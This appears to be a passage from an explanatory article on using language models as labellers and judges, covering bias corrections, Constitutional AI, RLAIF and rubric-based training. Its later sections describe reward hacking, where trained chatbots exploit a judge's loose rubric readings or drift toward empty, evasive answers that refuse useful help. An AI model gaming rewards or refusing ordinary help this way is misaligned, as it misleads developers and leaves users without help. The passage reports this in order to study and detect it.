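Rᵢ is 1 if a person labelled text i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the researcher chooses text i for human labelling. If she draws 200 texts at random from 10,000, π is 0.02 for each. A text keeps the model's label if no person has read it or if the person and the model agree. If the model labels a text 1 and the person labels it 0, the pseudo-outcome is 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49.

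The text with a value of −49 stands in for 50 texts, most of which nobody has checked, so its correction has to count 50 times. The value makes no sense as a label for that one text, but the average of all the pseudo-outcomes is the same kind of corrected estimate as before.

The researcher then uses the pseudo-outcomes in place of the labels in her regression. Each correction is tied to a particular text, and so to its author's region, age and other characteristics. If the model wrongly labels too many messages from one region as complaints, the large negative values will tend to fall on messages from that region and cancel the error there.

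The selection probabilities also let her sample a small group more heavily. If she has people label 100 of 1,000 messages from one region and 100 of 9,000 from the other, each correction counts 10 times in the first and 90 times in the second. The method works however biased the model is. But she must know the probabilities, and every text must have had some chance of selection, so she can't use the method if she picks interesting texts by hand.

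### How much human labelling can a judge save?

The same correction works when a judge grades another model's answers. People grade a small sample, the judge grades thousands, and the developer corrects the judge's average. Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels this can save at best. They measure the saving by

τ = Var(human labels alone) / Var(corrected estimate)

If τ is 2, 100 human labels with the judge's help are as good as 200 without it. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, τ can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. Their main result is that when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, τ can't exceed 2, whatever correction the developer uses.

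A yes-or-no task shows why. Suppose a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge that also gets 90 right grades the model by comparing its answers with the judge's own. In the best case, they never make the same mistake. The judge then rejects the model's 10 wrong answers, but also 10 right ones that the judge got wrong. Half of its rejections are mistakes, and a weaker judge would do worse. Here τ is 1.8, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's grades give as precise an estimate as 360 human labels alone.

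If the two models share half of their mistakes, the judge accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones. It still gives the correct verdict on 90 answers, and its total score of 90% is also correct. But τ falls to about 1.25, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are only as informative as about 250 human labels alone. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time in both cases, although its score is ten points too low in the first. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that a developer can learn little from an agreement rate about either the judge's bias or the number of labels it could save.

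An uncorrected judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two newer models also get those 80 right, and model A gets 5 more right while model B gets 10 more. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it scores A at 95 and B at 90, although B is more accurate. Dorner and colleagues produced this effect with GPT-4 as the judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by altering Claude Sonnet's answers to create a series of better models. With real models and Llama 3 70B as the judge, the ranking of the top ten changed substantially but did not fully reverse.

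In experiments on MMLU and MT-bench, the correction rarely saved more than half the human labels, and only when one of the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. Saving half would still be worthwhile for a laboratory that pays specialists for an hour per question. The limit on savings need not apply to a judge with a verified reference answer, because it can grade more accurately than it can answer, but somebody has to write the references.

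### Reporting a judge's score

Many developers skip the correction and report the share of answers that the judge accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show when this score is too high and when it is too low. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. On average the judge will report

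p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

In one of their examples, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. A chatbot that is right 40% of the time would score 54%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. This judge overrates every chatbot whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates every one above it, because a weak chatbot gives many wrong answers that the judge can mistakenly accept, while a strong one gives many right answers that it can mistakenly reject.

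Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)

For the weaker chatbot this is (0.54 − 0.30)/0.60, or 40%. The developer has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have graded, and Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-graded ones, their interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. An interval that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true score.

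The corrected score has a wide confidence interval. If people grade 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from the weaker chatbot, its standard error is about 5.6 points. Grading 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using, assuming that its verdicts are free and the human sample is large. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers has to be right on at least 85% of each. At 90%, it helps only when the chatbot's true score is between 17% and 83%.

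None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it. Applying the correction to the scores of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena removed most of the bias, but the 95% intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide, which would rarely be narrow enough to separate two versions of the same product.

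The method has an advantage when the developer reuses an old human sample. Suppose people graded answers from the chatbot that was right 40% of the time, and the developer now tests the one that is right 90% of the time. Adding the old average difference, minus 14 points, to the judge's new score of 84% gives 70%. Lee and colleagues' formula gives (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60, or 90%, because it uses the judge's error rates, not how common correct answers were in the old sample.

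This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both chatbots, which is a strong assumption. A better chatbot may also write more persuasive wrong answers. If the judge accepts 50% of them but the correction assumes 30%, a chatbot that is right 60% of the time will have a corrected score of 73%. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves, which is another reason to expect different error rates.

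*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that developers justify any use of one human sample for several models, report the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and treat a clear difference in judge quality between models as a strong warning. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds the judge's error rates into the estimate differently, and can let them vary between kinds of output.

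### Testing 2,361 hypotheses twice

Baumann and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion in social science. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets of texts such as tweets, news articles, survey answers and party manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half of the hypotheses compared groups defined by information that came with the data, such as the author's sex, and the rest compared texts with and without a keyword.

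Baumann and colleagues tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and treated the human result as correct. The model labels could show a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false positive), miss one that the human labels showed, or show one in the opposite direction. They call any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings "LLM hacking", even if the researcher acted in good faith. The table shows the results for some of the models and for random labels.

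| Labels from | Overall risk | False positives | Missed differences | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random choice | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. With GPT-4o, a researcher would have reached the wrong conclusion for 26% of the hypotheses without a difference and 36% of those with one, so the overall risk is 31%. Because of the equal weighting, this doesn't mean that 31% of published findings based on GPT-4o's labels are wrong.

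The false positives suggest differential error, meaning that some of the language models' mistakes depended on the group. Random labels, which contain no information about either group, rarely produced a false difference, while the language models produced one about three times as often. On several tasks, the models also led to more wrong conclusions than random errors would have at the same F1 score.

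Even when a model's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was often wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% were within 10% of the size calculated from the human labels.

Some of these "wrong" conclusions are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.051 and the model's give 0.049, this counts as a false positive in the study, although the two results are almost identical. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the false positive rate approached 70%, but they also occurred when the human result was far from it. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

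The human labels are imperfect too. More than a dozen of the tasks had only one label per text, so some of the errors attributed to the models may be the annotator's. In other tasks, the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the labelling easier for the models than in a real study.

### Can a researcher predict the risk?

A high accuracy score gave only modest protection against wrong conclusions. In a task about essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find what predicted wrong conclusions. F1 accounted for 8% of the variation that the regression explained, the task for 21%, and the style of prompt for less than 1%. But the regression explained only 15% of the total variation, so most of what made a particular conclusion wrong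 remains unknown. Prompt style may also matter more than its share suggests, because a better prompt can raise F1, which the regression counts separately.

Baumann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the risk and how well human annotators agreed. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because removing disputed texts had left perfect agreement in most of the tasks where they could measure it. Their advice not to automate labelling just because human agreement is high is still sensible.

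Larger models did better, but the gains shrank. Llama's risk fell by almost 14 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters and by only 5 more between 8 and 70 billion. Current models might do considerably better. The strongest models in the study are now far behind the leading ones, and the researchers limited every answer to 20 tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room to reason before choosing a label. No other team seems to have repeated the full study with current models yet, so the 31% figure applies to GPT-4o and its contemporaries.

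### Twenty-one ways to reduce the errors

Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 methods of using a limited number of human labels, from 25 to 1,000. A researcher could have humans label randomly chosen texts, texts on which the model reported low confidence, or texts that a program had been trained to pick out as probably mislabelled by the model. She could use the human labels alone, mix them with the model's, or combine the two with a statistical correction. For the methods that used a model, she could pick one at random, use GPT-4o, or use whichever did best on the human sample.

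Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false positives at 30% to 38%, since most of the labels still came from the model. Confidence-driven inference, a method by Gligorić and colleagues that corrects for the deliberate choice of difficult texts, reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning, another correction method, also reduced them substantially. Using 100 human labels and no model gave about 10% false positives.

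In return, the corrections raised the share of real differences that a researcher would miss or reverse, by as much as 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Baumann and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off rather than a failure of the methods. The uncorrected mixture finds more real differences partly because it treats thousands of doubtful labels as certain, which makes any difference more likely to appear significant. The corrected intervals are wider because they include the uncertainty about the model's errors. A low false positive rate also means little by itself, since even random labels had a rate of 8%.

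Using 1,000 human labels without the model gave an overall risk of about 20%, the lowest of any method, including the corrections. This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee that the best weighting of human and model labels is at least as precise as human labels alone. The guarantee assumes that the researcher knows the best weight, and it doesn't cover every correction tested.

The size of the datasets probably also matters. Many contained only a few thousand texts, and 1,000 human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset. Model labels add little information when people have already read most of the texts. In the example where the model was wrong on 5% of 10,000 comments, 200 human labels with the best weight were as informative as about 830 without the model. If the model had labelled only 200 further comments, that figure would have been about 325. The result is therefore a good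 guide for a researcher with 2,000 speeches, but it may not hold for a million.

The choice of method should depend on which error would do more harm. Baumann and colleagues recommend that a researcher announcing a new effect use human labels alone or a correction. They allow the uncorrected mixture when missing an effect is the greater worry, as in a replication. This advice is hard to accept when the errors may be differential, because a replication that uses the same model could repeat the same false difference. Picking the model that did best on the human sample lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

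### Choosing a model after seeing the results

A dishonest researcher could try several models and prompts and report the one that gives the result she wants. By choosing the model and prompt for each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses without a real one, hide 98% of the real differences, and reverse 68% of them.

These figures depend on the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 attempts, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive would occur 99% of the time. But even with only the seven best models, a choice a reviewer would have no reason to question, the researchers could produce a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference.

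An honest researcher can make the same mistake without noticing if she finds no effect, decides that the prompt must have been unclear, and rewrites it. A correction makes any one combination trustworthy, but if she tries 20 corrected combinations and reports the best, she again has a good chance of finding an effect by luck.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and settings before they start, and report the results from every combination they try. A lucky prompt can't explain a finding that appears under most combinations, but an error that all the models make could, so researchers still need the human sample.

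Registration has a practical weakness. Models are so cheap and fast that a researcher can label the whole collection in an afternoon, see which prompt gives the result she wants, and register that prompt the next morning. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes, as its title indicates, that she commit in advance to using a later model. She can't have tried her prompt on a model that nobody outside its developer can run yet, but a prompt chosen for its result on today's model may well give the same result on the next one.

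## What happens when model judgments are used to train another model?

When a developer trains a chatbot on a judge model's verdicts, any error in the verdicts becomes part of how the chatbot behaves. The developer can't correct it by adjusting an estimate, as a researcher can when she finds bias in a model's labels.

Developers call this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. They adapted it from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better answers.

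### From a principle to a trained chatbot

Anthropic developed the best-known early version. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to make a chatbot harmless without asking people to label any harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and started from a chatbot trained only to be helpful.

In the first stage, the chatbot answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its own answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. After several rounds, the researchers train a new model on the rewritten answers.

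The new model then writes two answers to each request. A separate feedback model receives the request, both answers and one principle, and picks an answer. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model's probabilities for the two answers, say 80% for A and 20% for B, serve as the label.

Next, the researchers train a preference model, which gives each answer a score r. It learns scores that reproduce the labels through the formula

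P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the label is 80%, training pushes r_A towards r_B + 1.39. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 comparisons of harmfulness by the feedback model and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness by people. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The preference model is trained on the labels without access to the principles, so a principle's wording affects the chatbot only through its effect on the feedback model's choices. Bai and colleagues describe this stage as distilling "LM interpretations of a set of principles". Using the same constitution with a different feedback model could therefore produce a different chatbot.

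### Two readings that agree on 95% of pairs

An example with invented numbers shows how a small difference between two readings of a principle can grow. A developer gives a judge the principle "Choose the answer that is safer for the patient", meaning the answer more likely to protect the patient from harm. The judge interprets it as the answer that leaves more to a doctor.

At the start, 45% of the chatbot's answers are careless and leave out a danger. Another 50% are specific, explaining the danger and when to see a doctor, and 5% are empty, telling the patient only to ask a doctor. The developer would rank the specific answers first, the empty ones second and the careless ones last. The judge puts the empty ones first and the specific ones second. The two rankings conflict only on pairs with one specific and one empty answer, which make up 2 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 5% of random pairs. A check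 on random pairs would therefore show 95% agreement.

Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from where it started. The best mix of answers under that penalty is

new share ∝ old share × e^(r/β)

where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the judge gives 0 to careless answers, 1 to specific ones and 2 to empty ones, each extra point multiplies an answer's weight by w = e^(1/β). A weaker penalty means a larger w.

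| w | Careless | Specific | Empty | Judge's average score | Pairs on which the readings agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 | 95% |
| 2 | 27% | 61% | 12% | 0.85 | 85% |
| 10 | 4% | 48% | 48% | 1.44 | 54% |
| 100 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 1.91 | 83% |

Training helps at first, because careless answers score poorly under both readings. Once few of those remain, the judge's score can rise much further only if the chatbot replaces specific answers with empty ones. The chatbot therefore gives more empty answers, on which the readings differ, while the judge's average score keeps rising. The judge's reading stays the same, but training changes the mix of answers, so the 95% agreement measured on the old mix no longer applies.

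*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking, in these terms, is what happens when training raises the bias instead of the quality.

When Bai and colleagues trained their chatbot for too long, it became too harsh in response to harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did drawing on all 16 principles instead of one. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Within that limit, a label corresponds to a gap of at most 0.41 between two scores, compared with 4.6 for a label of 99%.

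### AI feedback compared with human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) directly compared human feedback with model feedback. They trained small PaLM 2 models to summarise Reddit posts, to be helpful in conversation and to be harmless in conversation. For each task, one model learned from existing human preferences and another from the preferences of a larger PaLM 2 model. People then judged the results against a baseline that had received neither kind of feedback.

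| Trained with | Summaries preferred to the baseline's | Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | Answers rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI feedback | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The differences in the first two columns are not statistically significant, but the difference in harmlessness is. The baseline's answers were harmless 64% of the time. People rated only harm on that task, so a chatbot could have scored well by declining to answer.

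The AI labels often differed from the human ones. With the best prompts, the labelling model chose the same answer as people on 78% of the summary pairs, 69% of the helpfulness pairs and 72% of the harmlessness pairs. The 78% overstates agreement on summaries, because it covers only pairs on which the human annotators had been confident. In another run, a much smaller labelling model matched people on only 63% of summary pairs, but people still preferred the summaries from the model trained on its labels to the baseline's 68% of the time.

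This is probably because many of the labellers' errors were random and largely cancelled out over thousands of labels. If so, a judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to the effect of training on its labels. A judge that is right 95% of the time can do more damage than one right 63% of the time if all its mistakes favour the same kind of answer. Lee and colleagues did find that more accurate labels produced a better model, but they compared only two models.

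*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training on a judge model's preferences works better than training on its answers. Developers at the time commonly trained a model on answers by GPT-3.5 and then on preferences by GPT-4. The second step often raised the model's win rate against an older GPT-3 model by more than ten percentage points, but models trained directly on GPT-4's answers did as well or better. Most of the apparent benefit of the feedback therefore seems to have come from making up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers.

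The same model that gave the feedback also scored the results, using the same prompt. This should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, which makes their failure to win more striking. It also means the study measured how highly GPT-4 or Claude rated the models' answers, rather than how highly people would rate them. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback, because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

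### Training against a rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes rubric-based training as a standard method for tasks whose answers a program can't verify. Each prompt has its own list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of them that a judge marks as met. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the judge marks the first and third as met, the reward is 0.7. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), developers commonly write the rubrics before training and keep them fixed throughout.

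Developers can use rules for safety in a similar way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes rule-based rewards as fine-grained rules that teach a model a hierarchy from acceptable to unacceptable behaviour. If a user asks how to make a poison, such rules might rank a polite refusal above a refusal with a lecture, and both above an explanation. A model that applies the rules still has to decide whether a given refusal contains a lecture.

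Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured how often training rewards a judge's misreadings (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

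| Judge and subject | Agreement with the three models before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The share of wrong credits can rise because real improvements become rarer, so a rise doesn't prove that the chatbot got worse. HealthBench, whose criteria physicians helped to write, provides better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The decline didn't show in GPT-4o-mini's own scores, which were highest at or near the end of training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score was still improving when training stopped.

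Many of the 53,447 wrong credits came from loose readings of the rubric. In 36% of cases the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35% it treated missing or implied content as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. For example, if a criterion requires the maximum daily dose and a warning for people with liver disease, a judge that credits the dose alone trains the chatbot to treat the warning as optional. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in similar proportions. GPT-5.4 wrote the error descriptions, so these categories also depend on a model's reading.

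A stronger judge can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. Even when a chatbot was trained with a stronger judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained chatbot, while models that graded without the rubric preferred the original. The trained chatbot's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because many criteria require only that a response include something, so a chatbot can gain points by adding more claims. Their evidence is correlational, and human confirmation of the judgments made without a rubric would be useful.

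Researchers have proposed ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each training step and works best when it drops 30% to 50% of them. *RubricArmor* simulates a chatbot that exploits the rubric, then repairs the gaps this exposes before training begins. Leaving out criteria at random won't help much if the judge misreads all of them in the same way.

### Do models read a specification in the same way?

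Some developers write a specification, a long document that sets out how their models should behave, and use models to train towards it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether different graders interpreted such a document the same way. They generated requests that set one value against another and collected 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received OpenAI's full Model Spec and marked every response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

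Each pair of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters and corrects for chance, was 0.42. Claude found a problem with 48% of the responses, compared with about 36% for each of the other graders.

In one request, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 passed a response that provided the curriculum, because it contained no false statements. Claude failed the response, because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. Both verdicts are defensible readings of the specification, but training a chatbot with o3 as the grader would encourage it to write such a curriculum, while training with Claude as the grader would discourage it.

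The researchers chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so the graders would probably agree more often on everyday ones. Disagreement among models can help a developer find the parts of a specification that need work. When OpenAI's five models responded to a request in very different ways, the graders, by majority vote, found fault with all five responses 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the models responded similarly. Zhang and colleagues traced some of these failures to conflicting principles, such as assuming that users mean well and withholding information that could be dangerous.

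### Borrowing from the law

Courts have long had to apply vague rules to cases the drafters didn't foresee, and He and colleagues looked for methods AI developers could borrow. They turned 56 of Anthropic's principles into rules and had five open-weight models judge whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. Splits can be this common even when each model rarely disagrees, because five judges who each departed independently from a common view 13% of the time would split in about half of the conversations. But for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models split in more than 85% of the conversations.

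One remedy is to tell the judge how to interpret a rule. He et al. adapted 12 methods from American law, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of the text or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. They tried these on five rules that had caused especially high disagreement. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no method to follow, but different methods helped with different rules.

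The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model judged the same conversations under each of the 12 methods, and another revised the rule to bring the verdicts closer together. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of interpreters that give each verdict. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. Rewriting five rules lowered the average D from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

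Some of that agreement may have come from changing what the rule required. One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version required only that it not "promote or condone" them. Read literally, the first version would fail a bread recipe, but the second would pass it. Seven people reviewed the rewritten rules, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions the researchers selected. He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may still not do what its author intended.

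*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes a method closer to legal precedent, in which people would decide a varied set of cases under each principle and developers would use those decisions to illustrate it. The decisions would give the judge model much more information about the intended reading than another abstract sentence could. Developers would still have to test the judge on cases unlike the examples, since models that label text can copy the labels of similar examples without applying the definition.

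### Why use AI feedback at all?

A list of 16 principles is short enough for people to read and criticise, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of human choices and work out the overall standard they imply. AI feedback is also cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimate that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

Principles are also easier to change than human labels. In an earlier project, Bai and colleagues' crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. For *Constitutional AI*, the researchers wanted a chatbot that explained its objections, and they told evaluators to prefer such answers. The chatbot they trained on human feedback for comparison still learned from the old labels, and its harmlessness ratings fell late in training, probably because it became more evasive. With AI feedback, a developer can reword the principle and have a model label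 every pair again. Because the evaluators' instructions had changed since the human labels were collected, it is also hard to tell how much of AI feedback's advantage in that study came from the AI labels themselves.

Consistency is a weaker argument for AI feedback. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), human and model annotators rated answers separately and also chose between them directly. For both, the ratings contradicted the choices in 60% of comparisons. Greater consistency would not always help, because a judge that misreads an instruction the same way every time trains the other model toward that misreading.

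Publishing a developer's principles doesn't show how the judge model interprets them. But the developer can test this on thousands of cases in an afternoon, which would be impractical with crowd workers.

### Checking for a change in meaning during training

Lee and colleagues used human judgments before training to measure the quality of the labels, and after training to rate the results. Mahmoud and colleagues used three model judges to track their training runs, after finding that these judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Bai and colleagues came closest to having humans check the models during training. Crowd workers made more than 18,000 comparisons between 24 versions of the team's models, including versions from different stages of the same training run. Such comparisons showed that the chatbot trained on human feedback became less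 harmless late in training.

In the invented example about patients, repeating the original check would reveal nothing, because the judge would still agree with the developer on 95% of the old pairs. People have to judge the current chatbot's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. When w is 2, they would agree with the judge on about 85 of 100 new pairs. The 95% interval would run from 77% to 91%, so the developer would know that agreement had fallen while the chatbot was still getting better. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) draws a related distinction between on-policy evaluation, which uses the model's own answers, and off-policy evaluation, which uses answers from elsewhere, and derives a limit on how much the two can differ.

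New pairs alone are not enough later in training. When w is 100, agreement is back up to 83%, because almost every answer is empty and the two readings lead to different choices in few pairs. People should therefore also compare the chatbot's current answers with those from an earlier stage. Comparing answers at w = 100 with those at w = 2, they would prefer the earlier answer in 55% of pairs and the later one in 28%. The judge would prefer the later one in 82%.

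People can read only a small share of the answers, so a developer might have them read the highest-scoring ones and a random sample.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge and takes less compute. They give the chatbot the rubric, have it write answers, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the chatbot learns the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four of their main training runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of when the scores from the three stronger models peaked, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training. But the signal depends on how the chatbot interprets the rubric, so it cannot reveal a criterion that the chatbot and the developer interpret differently.

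Developers can also train on the human labels from these checks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, cites work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. Lee and colleagues tried combining AI and human feedback and found it no better than human feedback alone, though they think other ways of combining the two might work.

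If people agree with one another but disagree with the judge, the developer can state the principle in more detail or replace the judge, then relabel the pairs before continuing training.
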